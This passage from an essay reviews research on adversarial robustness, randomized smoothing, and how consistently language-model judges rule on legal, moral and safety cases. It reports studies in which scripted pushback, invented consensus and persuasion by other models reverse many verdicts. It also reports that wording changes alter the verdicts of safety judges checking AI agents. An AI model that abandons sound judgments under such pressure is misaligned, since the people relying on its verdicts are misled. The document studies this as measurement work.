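Even a cleverer rule can't be highly accurate on both ordinary and attacked cases. After the attack, a "grant" case whose strong feature points to "grant" looks just like an ordinary "refuse" case whose strong feature is misleading, so any rule gets one of the two wrong. A rule that errs on only 0.1% of ordinary cases can be right on at most 1.9% of attacked ones.

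In *A Closer Look at Accuracy Versus Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied that the classes in benchmark picture collections are well separated. They measured the distances between pictures with different labels and found gaps typically more than twice the size of the changes that attackers may make, so an attacker can't turn one class's picture into another's. A rule that labelled every point by the nearest picture in the collection would be both accurate and robust on those pictures. On this view, the loss of accuracy comes from training methods that fail to find a smooth boundary, although one exists.

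The two arguments are compatible because they concern different tasks. Ilyas and colleagues describe one task in which robust training has to give up some accuracy, and a very similar task in which a perfectly accurate and robust rule exists but ordinary training does not find it. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that in its setting, adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data.

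The separation that Yang and colleagues found in photographs is only between pictures already collected. New pictures could fall in the gaps, and labelling them by the nearest known picture works badly. Still, the results of Wu, Song and colleagues suggest that much of the loss in ordinary accuracy is avoidable. The synthetic pictures that improved their smaller network's robustness by 17 points also raised its ordinary accuracy by 17 points, from 77% to 94%. With the data fixed, raising β from 2 to 6 cut ordinary accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, and values above 3 did not improve robustness further. A shortage of data and poor settings can therefore look like a conflict between robustness and accuracy.

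More data wouldn't create a gap around the earnings limit for Carer's Allowance, so the conflict there is real.

### A certificate from added noise

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, because a stronger attack may succeed where AutoAttack failed. Randomised smoothing does, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) sets out the standard version. The method makes many copies of an input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them, and returns the majority verdict. Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and each noisy copy has a probability p, above one half, of getting the majority one. Then no change to the input with Euclidean length below σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the majority verdict, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution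 function.

To see why, suppose the verdict is "grant" and an attacker moves the input by a distance r. The noisy copies move with it, and fewer may land in the region where the classifier grants. We want to know how low the share landing there can fall, given only that it was p before the move.

The further a point lies from the original input along the direction of the move, the more the move increases the chance of a copy landing there, relative to what it was before. So the share of copies in the "grant" region falls furthest if that region consists of every point up to some cutoff t along that direction and none beyond it. Any other region with the same starting share leaves out some of those points and includes others further along, where the moved copies are relatively more likely to land.

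Along this direction, the noise is a single normal variable, so the starting share is p = Φ(t/σ), which gives t = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). After the move, the share is Φ((t − r)/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than t.

With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed distances are as follows.

| Share of noisy copies with the majority verdict, p | Guaranteed distance |
| --- | --- |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
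| 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.75 | 0.34 |
| 0.55 | 0.06 |

By comparison, a change of 8/255 to every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a Euclidean length of 1.74.

The certificate is weakest for borderline cases. Suppose the benefits office smooths the correct earnings rule with noise of £10. For a claimant on £190, about 92% of noisy copies fall below the limit of £204, and the guaranteed distance is £14. For a claimant on £203, the figures are 54% and £1. These guaranteed distances equal the claimants' actual distances from the limit, so smoothing has measured their margins without widening them. Smoothing helps more when a rule has small pockets of refusals scattered among its grants, because noisy copies that land outside a pocket can outvote those inside it.

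Nobody knows p exactly, so the office would have to estimate it from a sample. If the model's output is "grant" for 55 of 100 copies, the true share could easily be below one half, and a careful procedure would abstain. Even if all 100 outputs are "grant", the office can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.933, which reduces the guaranteed distance to 0.75. Cases close to the boundary therefore need the most copies, even though their guaranteed distances are the smallest.

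Larger noise gives longer distances for the same p, but it hides details the classifier needs. With σ = 0.5, the noise in a picture is typically half the full range from black to white. The certificate covers only stability, so a model with its boundary at £210 could get a valid certificate for a wrong grant.

Gaussian noise can't be added to words, so versions of randomized smoothing for text delete or replace words at random. They guarantee that the verdict stays the same if no more than a certain number of words change.

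### Repeatable runs and longer reasoning

Flips between reruns are the easiest kind to remove. The company that runs the model can set the temperature to zero and add numbers in the same order every time, regardless of what else the server is doing. This method, called deterministic inference, is usually slower, but it gives the same output for the same input as long as the model, software and hardware stay the same.

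Making a model deterministic doesn't move the boundary. An application with a score of 0.5000001 gets a grant on every run, but a stray comma may still change the grant to a refusal. Determinism also removes a useful warning. When a model that samples its words judges a close case five times, its verdicts may differ, which shows the official that the case is close. A deterministic model gives the same verdict all five times, however close the case is, and an official could easily mistake that for confidence.

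Longer reasoning might make verdicts steadier, but the evidence is limited. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI found that many attacks on the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, with some important exceptions. Those models are old, and the result concerns deliberate attacks rather than rerunning or rewording the same prompt.

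Reasoning is most likely to help when a case has a checkable answer. A model that adds up a claimant's payslips and deducts the right expenses should reach the same total each time, even if its first impression was uncertain. On a contested case, it may find a reasonable argument for either side. The argument it happens to start with can then shape the rest of the analysis, so two runs can end in opposite verdicts, each with a score far from the threshold.

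## How often language models reverse their judgments

Appeal courts are a good source of contested cases because dissenting judges publish their reasons. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, collected 500 US federal appeals court rulings in which one judge dissented. They had a model summarize each case in five paragraphs, change the names, and present each side's best arguments equally strongly. They then asked three leading models which side should win, putting each question to each model 20 times at temperature zero.

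### The same question again

Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers and found no unsound analysis. In one free-speech case, the law allowed a restriction only if it went no further than necessary. Each model found in some runs that the restriction passed this test and in others that it failed.

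These percentages overstate the chance that a second run reverses the first. A question counts as unstable even if 19 of the 20 runs agree. In that case, two runs picked at random differ only 10% of the time, compared with 53% if the runs split evenly. Across all 500 questions, the chance that two runs disagree is therefore between 5% and 27% for Gemini 1.5 and between 1% and 6% for Claude 3.5. Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o had many questions on which nearly all the runs agreed, so their true figures are probably towards the low end.

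All three models are long out of date. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four newer ones, again at temperature zero. Each model chose the better of two chatbot answers, judging every pair ten times. On a set of 500 difficult prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5–10%. Gemini's flip rate was about 40% on the comparisons where its verdict ever changed, which implies that it gave the same verdict all ten times on roughly seven comparisons in eight.

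Flips like these matter less when someone averages thousands of verdicts. In rankings of ten chatbots based on Gemini's verdicts, the same models took the top places in all ten runs. But in the rankings from the two Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs. Averaging also can't help a benefits office, because each claimant gets only one verdict.

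Setting the temperature to zero reduces flips, but how much depends on the model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that the flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, which still had a flip rate of 50% on one of the 29 questions. Rounding is the most likely cause of the remaining flips, though outsiders can't check this on a company's servers.

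### The same facts in other words

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5) gave each post one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other person was, both were, neither was, or more information was needed. Another model then edited the posts in eleven ways, and the four models judged them again.

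Surface edits, such as dropping a sentence or changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of verdicts. Short additions meant to sway the judge, such as a remark that friends agreed with the narrator, flipped 10.8%. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. Of the flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was blamed. The rest were smaller changes, such as from "the other person is at fault" to "nobody is".

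In one post, a man whose girlfriend got anxious from caffeine had questioned her choice to drink ordinary tea. Three of the four models found nobody at fault. When the experimenters replaced his closing question with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him.

The surface edits probably had some effect, although Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% flip rate as noise because the models disagreed with themselves on 8.3% of unedited posts. The two figures are not directly comparable. The 8.3% is the share of posts on which three runs were not unanimous, whereas the 7.5% compares one verdict on the edited post with the most common of three on the original. If a model departs from its usual verdict on one run in 20, three runs will fail to agree 14% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from their majority only 6% of the time. By the same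 reasoning, noise alone would produce a flip rate of about 3–6% in this study. The effect of the edits is clearest for GPT-4.1, which disagreed with itself on only 3.9% of posts but changed 7.3% of its verdicts after a surface edit.

Much of the 24.3% flip rate seems to come from taking the story out of its forum, or from asking a slightly different question about it, rather than from changing the point of view. One of the two retellings stayed in the first person, and only removed the forum's slang and ended with "Am I at fault?" It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version.

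Verdicts also change when the story stays the same but the question is asked differently. The standard prompt requested the verdict before the explanation. Reversing that order changed 22.8% of verdicts on unedited posts. Moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers put a model's standing instructions, changed 22.5%. In a larger sample that included edited posts, verdicts from different structured ways of asking matched 67.6% of the time.

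Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's samples don't quite support their conclusion that the way of asking matters more than anything else they varied. To test ways of asking, they picked equal numbers of posts for each of the four main verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts were that the other person was at fault, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller sample therefore contained a larger share of fragile cases, which raises its flip rates.

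When the models had no instructions, 55% of their verdicts changed. But in this case they gave free-form advice, and another model had to infer the verdict from it. Two people who tried to infer the verdicts themselves agreed only 66% of the time.

Lawyers have reason to care how questions to chatbots are worded, because a US federal judge has asked chatbots what "landscaping" ordinarily means in a dispute over whether an insurance policy covered installing a trampoline. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes, asking about each in nine ways. Some versions only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes". Others asked whether the claimant was *not* covered, or whether the model disagreed with a statement. Only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same verdict under all nine wordings.

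Most of these models were small or had only basic training. GPT-4, the strongest, gave the same verdict under at least eight of the nine wordings on 68 of the 138 disputes. Some of the wordings are also hard for people, and a wrong answer to "do you disagree that John is not covered?" may only mean that the model mishandled the negatives. Without the four most troublesome wordings, a third of the combinations produced the same verdict under every remaining wording. That is still poor consistency for a tool that might settle a lawsuit, because a party could try several wordings and show the court the one that gave the answer it wanted.

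Current models are still inconsistent on much easier questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. One prompt is to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five of 18 models got 96–98% of the prompts right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

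Four independent tries with a 97% chance each all succeed only 89% of the time, which explains some of that fall. The five models solved every group at least some of the time, so they weren't failing for lack of ability. But Kelly and colleagues built the groups from questions that at least one of five earlier models got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. The fall would probably be smaller for a model that reads typed applications.

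### Pressure after the verdict

Models flip much more often when their verdict is challenged after they give it. In *Jagged Judges*, nine models did tasks such as judging whether a request was harmful, a remark was toxic or a text was machine-written. They did each task twice, once answering yes or no and once giving a rating from 1 to 5. For the ratings, a change of two or more points generally counted as a flip.

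The range of 25–71% for scripted pushback comes from the strongest script, an invented consensus of other reviewers, on the yes-or-no tasks. Each figure is an average over the nine models for one task. Milder scripts often changed far fewer judgments. Repeating the same counterargument for ten turns changed only 2% of ratings on one safety task, but 44% of yes-or-no verdicts on whether a machine had written the text. Ratings were initially harder to change than yes-or-no verdicts, but the gap narrowed with repeated challenges. After one challenge from the invented consensus, 32% of yes-or-no verdicts and 22% of ratings had flipped. After ten turns, the figures were 44% and 40%.

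Another language model that wrote new objections in response to the judge's replies was more effective than any script, changing 62–91% of verdicts depending on the task. These figures probably count a verdict as changed if any of three persuading models changed it. The average share changed after ten turns was lower, at 55% for yes-or-no answers and 45% for ratings.

The items were also harder than usual, because the researchers picked ones on which judges were likely to be uncertain. When they repeated one yes-or-no safety task with an ordinary sample, flip rates under scripted pressure were 5 to 13 percentage points lower, a large drop from the 18% to 29% on the harder items. But the persuading models still changed 70% of verdicts, the same as before. This was only one of 14 tasks, so the result may not hold for the others.

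Where the right answer was known, most flips moved away from it (56–63% under scripted pressure and 70% under adaptive persuasion). Any judge that is usually right will show this pattern, so it doesn't show that judges are drawn to bad arguments. If a judge is right on 70% of cases and flips at random, 70% of its flips will replace a right answer with a wrong one.

In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose between two chatbot answers for each of 100 prompts, then argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected. People had also compared most of the pairs, and the judges' first verdicts matched theirs 68% of the time. Pushback reversed 54% of the verdicts that people disagreed with and 45% of those they agreed with. That is slightly better than reversing verdicts at random, but because most first verdicts matched people's, 64% of the reversals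 replaced a verdict that people agreed with.

The same judges rarely changed their verdicts without pushback. They changed 2 of 200 when asked the same question again, and none when neutrally asked to reconsider. They changed 49% when their first verdict was challenged, and 74% when the challenge appealed to expert authority.

In a further test, the experimenters chose which answer to argue for without regard to the first verdict, and the flip rate fell to 19.4%. Some drop was to be expected, since about half of the challenges now supported the judge. But the judges ended up agreeing with the challenge no more often than they had after a neutral request, which implies that they changed about a fifth of their verdicts whether the challenge supported or opposed them. This is hard to reconcile with the 49% in the main test, and suggests that the models were reacting to being challenged at least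 as much as to what the challenge said. Both models are old, and 100 prompts is a small sample.

Models differ widely in how often they reverse their judgments under pressure. Averaged over all the tasks and kinds of pressure in *Jagged Judges*, Grok 4.1 Reasoning kept 81% of its verdicts, Gemini 3 Flash 80% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79%, while GPT-5 kept 42%. The first three were also the only judges that reasoned at length before answering, because the researchers ran the other six without extended reasoning. Differences between companies could explain some of the gap, but Grok 4.1 without reasoning kept only 65%.

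This is better evidence for longer reasoning than the tests on o1-preview and o1-mini, though the benefit may not extend to reworded questions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four reasoning models, which still changed 19.4% of their moral verdicts when asked in different ways. The models often reconsidered their first answer in their written reasoning, but mostly on the dilemmas where verdicts were least stable.

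### Advocates on both sides

Courts hear from both parties, so a model that decided cases would usually face opposing arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested models this way, using 15 appeals that had split the human judges in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for each party. Twenty model judges, some of them the same model with a different reasoning setting, then read one argument from each side and named a winner.

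The experimenters assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate would win about half of its contests if the quality of the arguments made no difference. The stronger advocate in each pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to 91% of their contests.

These win rates imply minimum flip rates. If the stronger advocate wins 70% of the time, a party wins on average 70% of its cases with that advocate and 30% with the weaker one. Exchanging the advocates therefore changes a party's chance of winning by 40 percentage points on average, so it must reverse at least 40% of the outcomes. By this measure, exchanging advocates reverses at least 16–40% of outcomes on average, and at least 26–81% when the strongest advocate faces the weakest.

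Suttle said in Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* that an advocate's quality should not affect the outcome this much. But human judges also respond to good advocacy, and these contests had no human judges for comparison. Legal content was also part of what swayed the models. When an advocate argued against a copy of itself that hadn't seen the arguments from the real case, the better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, although usually not by much.

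The order of the arguments should not affect the verdict. Suttle and Lillis reran the contests between the strongest and weakest advocates with the parties in reverse order, and between 11% and 58% of the results changed. Some of those changes would have happened even without reversing the order. With no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict on a case 92% of the time at its higher reasoning setting. Two identical runs could therefore differ up to 15% of the time, so the 11% of its results that changed may have nothing to do with order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, so two identical runs would differ at most 6% of the time, but reversing the order changed 18% of its results.

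At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 nano, a small model, changed 58% of its results when the order was reversed and 82% of its verdicts when given an argument for only one side. A single test could still make it seem among the hardest judges to sway, because strong advocates gained less from their skill with it than with almost any other judge. They apparently had little advantage because the model couldn't distinguish strong arguments from weak ones.

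In those one-sided tests, a judge first decided a case with no arguments, then read a single argument for the side it had ruled against. Between 7% and 93% of verdicts changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 11% of its verdicts when it read the argument as part of a new question, without seeing its earlier verdict, but 55% when the argument came as a reply to that verdict. GPT-5.1, by contrast, changed fewer verdicts when it could see its earlier one. An office that lets claimants respond to a model's decision could therefore get very different results depending on whether it continues the same conversation or starts a new one.

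The table keeps the kinds of change apart. Its rows are not a ranking, because the cases, models and ways of counting all differ.

| Change | Study | Cases | Judges | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 reruns | Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, January 2025 | 500 split appeals | 3 models, now superseded | both answers on 10.6–50.4% of questions |
| 10 reruns | Ayyagari, September 2026 | pairs of chatbot answers | 4 models | 0.13% to about 10% of verdicts changed |
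| Reruns, random text, order of arguments | *Jagged Judges*, August 2026 | uncertain items, 14 tasks | 9 models | 2–9% changed |
| Surface edits | van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026 | 2,939 moral dilemmas | 4 models | 7.5% changed |
| Retelling | van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026 | the same dilemmas | the same models | 24.3% changed |
| Explanation first, or instructions moved | van Nuenen and Sachdeva, March 2026 | 100 of the dilemmas | the same models | about 23% changed |
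| Nine wordings of a question | Purushothama and colleagues, 2025 | 138 insurance disputes | 15 models, mostly small | both answers in all but 9 of 2,070 combinations |
| Strongest scripted pressure, yes-or-no tasks | *Jagged Judges*, August 2026 | uncertain items | 9 models | 25–71% changed |
| Persuasion by another model | *Jagged Judges*, August 2026 | uncertain items, 14 tasks | 9 models | 62–91% changed |
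| One challenge against the verdict | Dutta and Moharir, June 2026 | 100 pairs of chatbot answers | 2 models, now superseded | 49% changed |
| Two advocates in reverse order | Suttle and Lillis, 2026 | 15 split appeals | 20 set-ups | 11–58% changed |
| An argument for the losing side only | Suttle and Lillis, 2026 | the same appeals | the same set-ups | 7–93% changed |

### Which verdicts hold

A model tends to change its verdict more often after a dilemma is edited if its verdicts already vary when the same dilemma is rerun. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of their dilemmas 15 times each and scored the spread of verdicts from 0 (always the same) to 1 (all five verdicts equally common). Dilemmas that scored about 0.05 had a predicted flip rate of 15–25% after an edit. At 0.4 (roughly a 65–35 split between two verdicts), the predicted rate was 35–55%.

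Judgments that vary more across repeated runs also tend to flip more often after edits, but the link is loose. To avoid counting the same random variation twice, the study measured the spread on 14 of the runs and the flips against the remaining one. The correlation was between 0.23 and 0.49, depending on the model. It was weakest for GPT-4.1, whose judgments rarely varied between runs, so their spread did little to predict the flips that edits would cause.

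*Jagged Judges* found that agreement among nine models predicted which verdicts would flip under pressure better than a single judge's consistency did. The researchers counted how many of the models shared the majority's first verdict on each item, before any pressure. Larger majorities went with fewer later flips in all 84 combinations of task and pressure. The rank correlation had an average strength of 0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.42 for a judge's consistency over reruns and 0.37 for its consistency when the order of arguments changed.

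Dutta and Moharir found the same pattern with only two judges. Pushback changed 43% of verdicts where the judges had initially agreed and 75% where they had disagreed. The judges' stated confidence didn't help identify which verdicts would change, because it was 70 or more out of 100 on every verdict.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's results seem to suggest the opposite, since different models were unstable on different appeals. All three models gave both answers on 24 of the 500 questions, compared with about 11.5 expected if their instability had been unrelated. The overlap was therefore larger than chance but small, perhaps partly because a panel of judges had already split on every question. A set that also included easy appeals would probably show more overlap, because all three models would be steady on those.

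A model changes its verdict between reruns only when a case lies almost exactly on that model's boundary. Each model's boundary is in a slightly different place, so a panel of models splits over a much wider range of cases, those that fall between the boundaries. A split panel can therefore show that a case is disputed even when each model gives the same verdict every time.

### What the rates imply about geometry

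Flips on a rerun are not evidence for or against the theorems about crowded boundaries, because the input stays the same. Rewording changes the input, but the theorems concern the smallest change that flips a verdict, and none of these studies searched for it. A low flip rate therefore doesn't show that cases are far from the boundary, since edits chosen in advance can easily miss a nearby flip, just as a random change to a case with thousands of features seldom reaches a nearby error.

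The share of the moral dilemmas with at least one flip rises quickly with the number of attempts. A surface edit changed 7.5% of verdicts on average, but across three such edits and four models, 41% of the dilemmas had at least one flip, and some of those flips were due to noise. A search through thousands of edits might find a flip for nearly every dilemma. Even that wouldn't show that geometry was the cause, because a badly trained model could be just as fragile.

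A model that adapts its objections to the judge's replies is closer to a real search. But ten turns of argument can be longer than the case itself, so they are not a small change by any ordinary measure of distance. We can therefore learn a lot from the 62–91% range about how models respond to pressure, but almost nothing about how close the original cases were to a boundary.

Comparing models is more useful, because a limit set by the cases alone would apply to every model that divided them in similar proportions. Retelling the moral dilemmas changed 17% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 30% of Qwen 2.5's. The unavoidable share can therefore be no higher than 17%, so at least 13 points of Qwen's rate probably come from the model. In the one-sided legal tests, rates ranged from 7% to 93%, so a common limit there could be at most 7%.

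This reasoning works only if the steadier model still tells cases apart. When Purushothama and colleagues asked a plain yes-or-no question about 138 insurance disputes, three of the models they tested each gave the same verdict on all of them. Such a model would also look perfectly steady if someone changed the facts.

To estimate the margin rate for written cases, researchers would need a random sample of real cases, a way to measure how far apart two cases are in meaning, and a thorough search for the smallest change that flips each verdict. Most of the studies here deliberately used difficult cases, which are probably closer to the boundary than ordinary ones. Even if flips were very common, they would not be inevitable where every version of a case has the same right answer, as in the chain of spelling corrections.

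## When a flip is a fault and when the case is contested

Correcting a spelling mistake shouldn't change a verdict, because it doesn't change the right answer. But some cases have no agreed right answer. Suppose a carer sleeps in the next room and gets up twice a night to help her mother. Two experienced officials might disagree about how much of the night counts towards the 35 hours of care she needs to qualify. If a model grants her claim on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday, neither verdict is clearly a mistake.

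The flip is still unfair to her. Disagreement among informed people can justify either verdict, but it can't justify switching between them when nothing about the claim has changed. On a clear case, the office can find out which verdict is wrong and try to fix the model, but on a contested case, a more consistent model would only give the same side's verdict every time while the dispute stayed open. The office therefore needs some way to tell contested cases from clear ones.

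### Counting human votes

In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) measure disagreement by asking many people to label the same case. A case's label uncertainty is 1 minus the share of people who chose its assigned label, plus the share who chose the most popular other label.

Suppose 20 people look at a picture whose assigned label is "cat", and 12 of them say cat, 6 say dog and 2 say frog. The label uncertainty is 1 minus the share who said cat (0.6) plus the share who said dog (0.3), or 0.7. It would be 0 if everyone said cat, and 1 if another label were as popular as "cat". It would be 2 if everyone said dog, in which case the assigned label is probably wrong. With only two possible verdicts, the score is twice the share of people who disagree with the assigned one. For example, if a claim is recorded as granted and 13 of 20 officials would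 grant it, the score is also 0.7.

The score doesn't show why people disagree. People may disagree about a blurry photograph because they can't see it well, even though the photograph certainly shows a cat. Officials who disagree about the carer's nights may agree on every fact but differ on what counts as care.

Zhang and Evans applied the measure to the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-10, using an existing collection of human votes. More than 80% of the pictures scored below 0.1, and about 2% scored above 0.7. The average score was below 0.1 for the whole set but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the pictures that leading robust networks misclassified. Among the networks they trained themselves, the more accurate ones made their errors on more disputed pictures.

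So errors are more common where people disagree, but that disagreement excuses only a minority of them. An average score of 0.2 means that 80% to 90% of the votes on those pictures still went to the assigned label.

The link is much stronger for the most disputed pictures. Skipping the 2% that scored above 0.7 raised one robust network's ordinary accuracy from 89.7% to 90.3% and its accuracy under attack from 59.5% to 60.4%. These gains imply that the network had misclassified about 40% of the skipped pictures without any attack, and roughly five in six under attack.

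Label uncertainty also affects estimates of how robust a CIFAR-10 classifier could be. Earlier estimates allowed errors to fall wherever they did least harm, even on easily recognised pictures. Zhang and Evans required the errors to have an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. The table gives their estimates of the highest possible accuracy under attack for a classifier that gets about 5% of pictures wrong.

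| Allowed change | Errors may fall anywhere | Errors must fall on more disputed pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 steps in 255 per colour value | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| 8 steps in 255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| 16 steps in 255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| Straight-line length 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Straight-line length 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| Straight-line length 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

Zhang and Evans suggest that disputed pictures may explain the fragility of robust networks better than concentration of measure does. That is plausible for the larger changes, but for the usual limit of 8 steps, the drop of 1.4 points is not much bigger than the variation between their repeated trials. They report a larger drop, from 90% to 82%, for a classifier with 8% errors. Even 82% is well above the 75% that the best network on RobustBench achieves, so disputed pictures account for only part of the gap. The true limits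 may also be higher, because the search can miss a better arrangement of errors, as it did in the first estimate for MNIST.

An office can't rely on its model alone to identify the claims people would dispute. Zhang and Evans tried a standard method that uses a network's probabilities to find doubtful labels. People had unanimously agreed with the assigned label on more than 30% of the pictures it flagged, and more than 75% of the flagged pictures had a label uncertainty below 0.5.

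### Flips on clear cases

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* uses human labels to separate flips in language models' judgments into explainable and unreasonable ones. The models read records of what an AI agent did and judged whether it had broken a safety policy. In one of the benchmarks, each record has two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. The study calls a record clear if the two labels match.

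The experimenters rewrote the policy in five ways. Three changed the syntax, substituted synonyms or moved the exceptions, and were meant to keep the policy's meaning. Three annotators compared each of these rewrites with the original on six points, such as which exceptions applied and who had to prove what, and the experimenters kept only the rewrites that all three accepted. The other two kinds were meant to change the policy slightly, for example by replacing "must not" with "should avoid".

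For the four main judges, 53–72% of flips were explainable and 18–43% were unreasonable, meaning that the record was clear and the policy still meant the same thing. Excluding the rewrites that moved exceptions lowers the unreasonable share to 15–34%; moving an exception might change what a reader notices first.

Flips scattered at random would produce similar figures, so the figures are weak evidence that most flips reflect real ambiguity. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, two-thirds of the records with both labels were clear, and three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the policy's meaning. If flips were equally likely on every record and every rewrite, 2/3 × 3/5, or 40%, would be unreasonable. The actual shares were 31% and 43%. Only about 10% of records in the full benchmark are ambiguous, so 54% of random flips across it would be unreasonable.

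A direct comparison of clear and ambiguous records supports the same conclusion. The table shows how much more often verdicts changed under equivalent rewrites than under reruns.

| Judge | Clear records | Ambiguous records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% |

Human disagreement therefore seems to explain very little of the judges' sensitivity to wording. If it were the main cause, different judges should also tend to flip on the same records. But for any two judges, both flipped on fewer than 20% of the records where at least one did.

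Flips under pressure differ from flips caused by rewording. In *Jagged Judges*, the verdicts that changed when challenged were on the same items that split a panel of models. This may be because a challenger can argue for the other side of a real dispute, whereas swapping in a synonym adds no argument.

The unreasonable share also includes flips that would have happened on a rerun. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, changed its verdict no more often under equivalent rewrites than when it judged the same prompt again, yet 31% of its flips counted as unreasonable. Those flips are still faults, because the records were clear, but rewording the policy probably didn't cause most of them.

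Two matching labels don't guarantee that a record is clear. In one example, an agent republished an article from a public health website, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek also labeled the record safe under the original policy, but labeled it unsafe after the experimenters replaced words in the policy with synonyms. Its stated reason was that the source required permission for commercial use and attribution for other uses. Some lawyers might well share that concern, but the flip is a fault whichever label is right, because a synonym shouldn't determine whether copyright matters. When annotators sorted records into clear and ambiguous ones themselves, their agreement was substantial but far from complete, at 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

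The study counts it as a success that replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32–71% of the judges' verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. The human labels also cast doubt on this, because the judges changed 30–68% of their verdicts on clear records, where the human label was the same under both standards. The experimenters' two policies may have differed more than the labellers' two standards did. If not, relaxing the policy moved the judges' boundaries much further than it moved people's.

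### Labels on borderline rules

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, studied a different kind of label, with four models deciding whether a condition in a rule could be checked by a fixed procedure or needed judgment. A fixed procedure can check whether a firm kept its logs for 24 months by comparing dates, but deciding whether a disclosure is "adequate" takes judgment. Carer's Allowance has both kinds of condition. Software can compare earnings with £204, but someone has to decide what counts as an hour of care.

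Rhodes called a condition borderline if the four models did not all give it the same label, and used unanimous conditions as clear controls. Each model then labelled reworded versions, one set made with fixed templates and another paraphrased by a separate model. The table gives the share of conditions on which a model contradicted its own label.

| Model | Templates: borderline | Templates: clear | Paraphrases: borderline | Paraphrases: clear |
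| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 33% | 5% | 28% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 7% | 15% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 13% | 10% | 25% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% |

Only Opus had a large gap under both kinds of rewording. The other models' results depended heavily on how the experimenter reworded the text. Under the templates, Llama was less steady on the clear conditions.

"Borderline" here means that models disagreed, which doesn't show that people would. It is unsurprising that models contradict themselves more on those conditions, since a condition that four models agree on is less likely to be close to any one model's boundary. Rhodes compared the models with a person on 53 financial rules, but one person's labels can't show which rules people dispute.

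Rhodes argues that the disagreement is an error, not reasonable doubt, partly because the models gave confident and opposite answers. But the instructions allowed only two labels and forbade hedging, so the answers could not express uncertainty.

When Rhodes added a decision procedure and eight worked examples to the instructions, the share of disputed conditions from the EU's AI Act fell from 65% to 34%. Across the AI Act and the financial rules, the longer instructions made the models unanimous on 71 conditions they had previously disputed. Their shared answer was right on 58% of these, compared with 89% of the conditions they had agreed on from the start. With eight different examples, also correct, the newly unanimous answers were right 76% of the time. These accuracy figures are approximate because another language model supplied the reference labels. Longer instructions may therefore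 make verdicts more consistent without making them more accurate.

### Inconsistent officials

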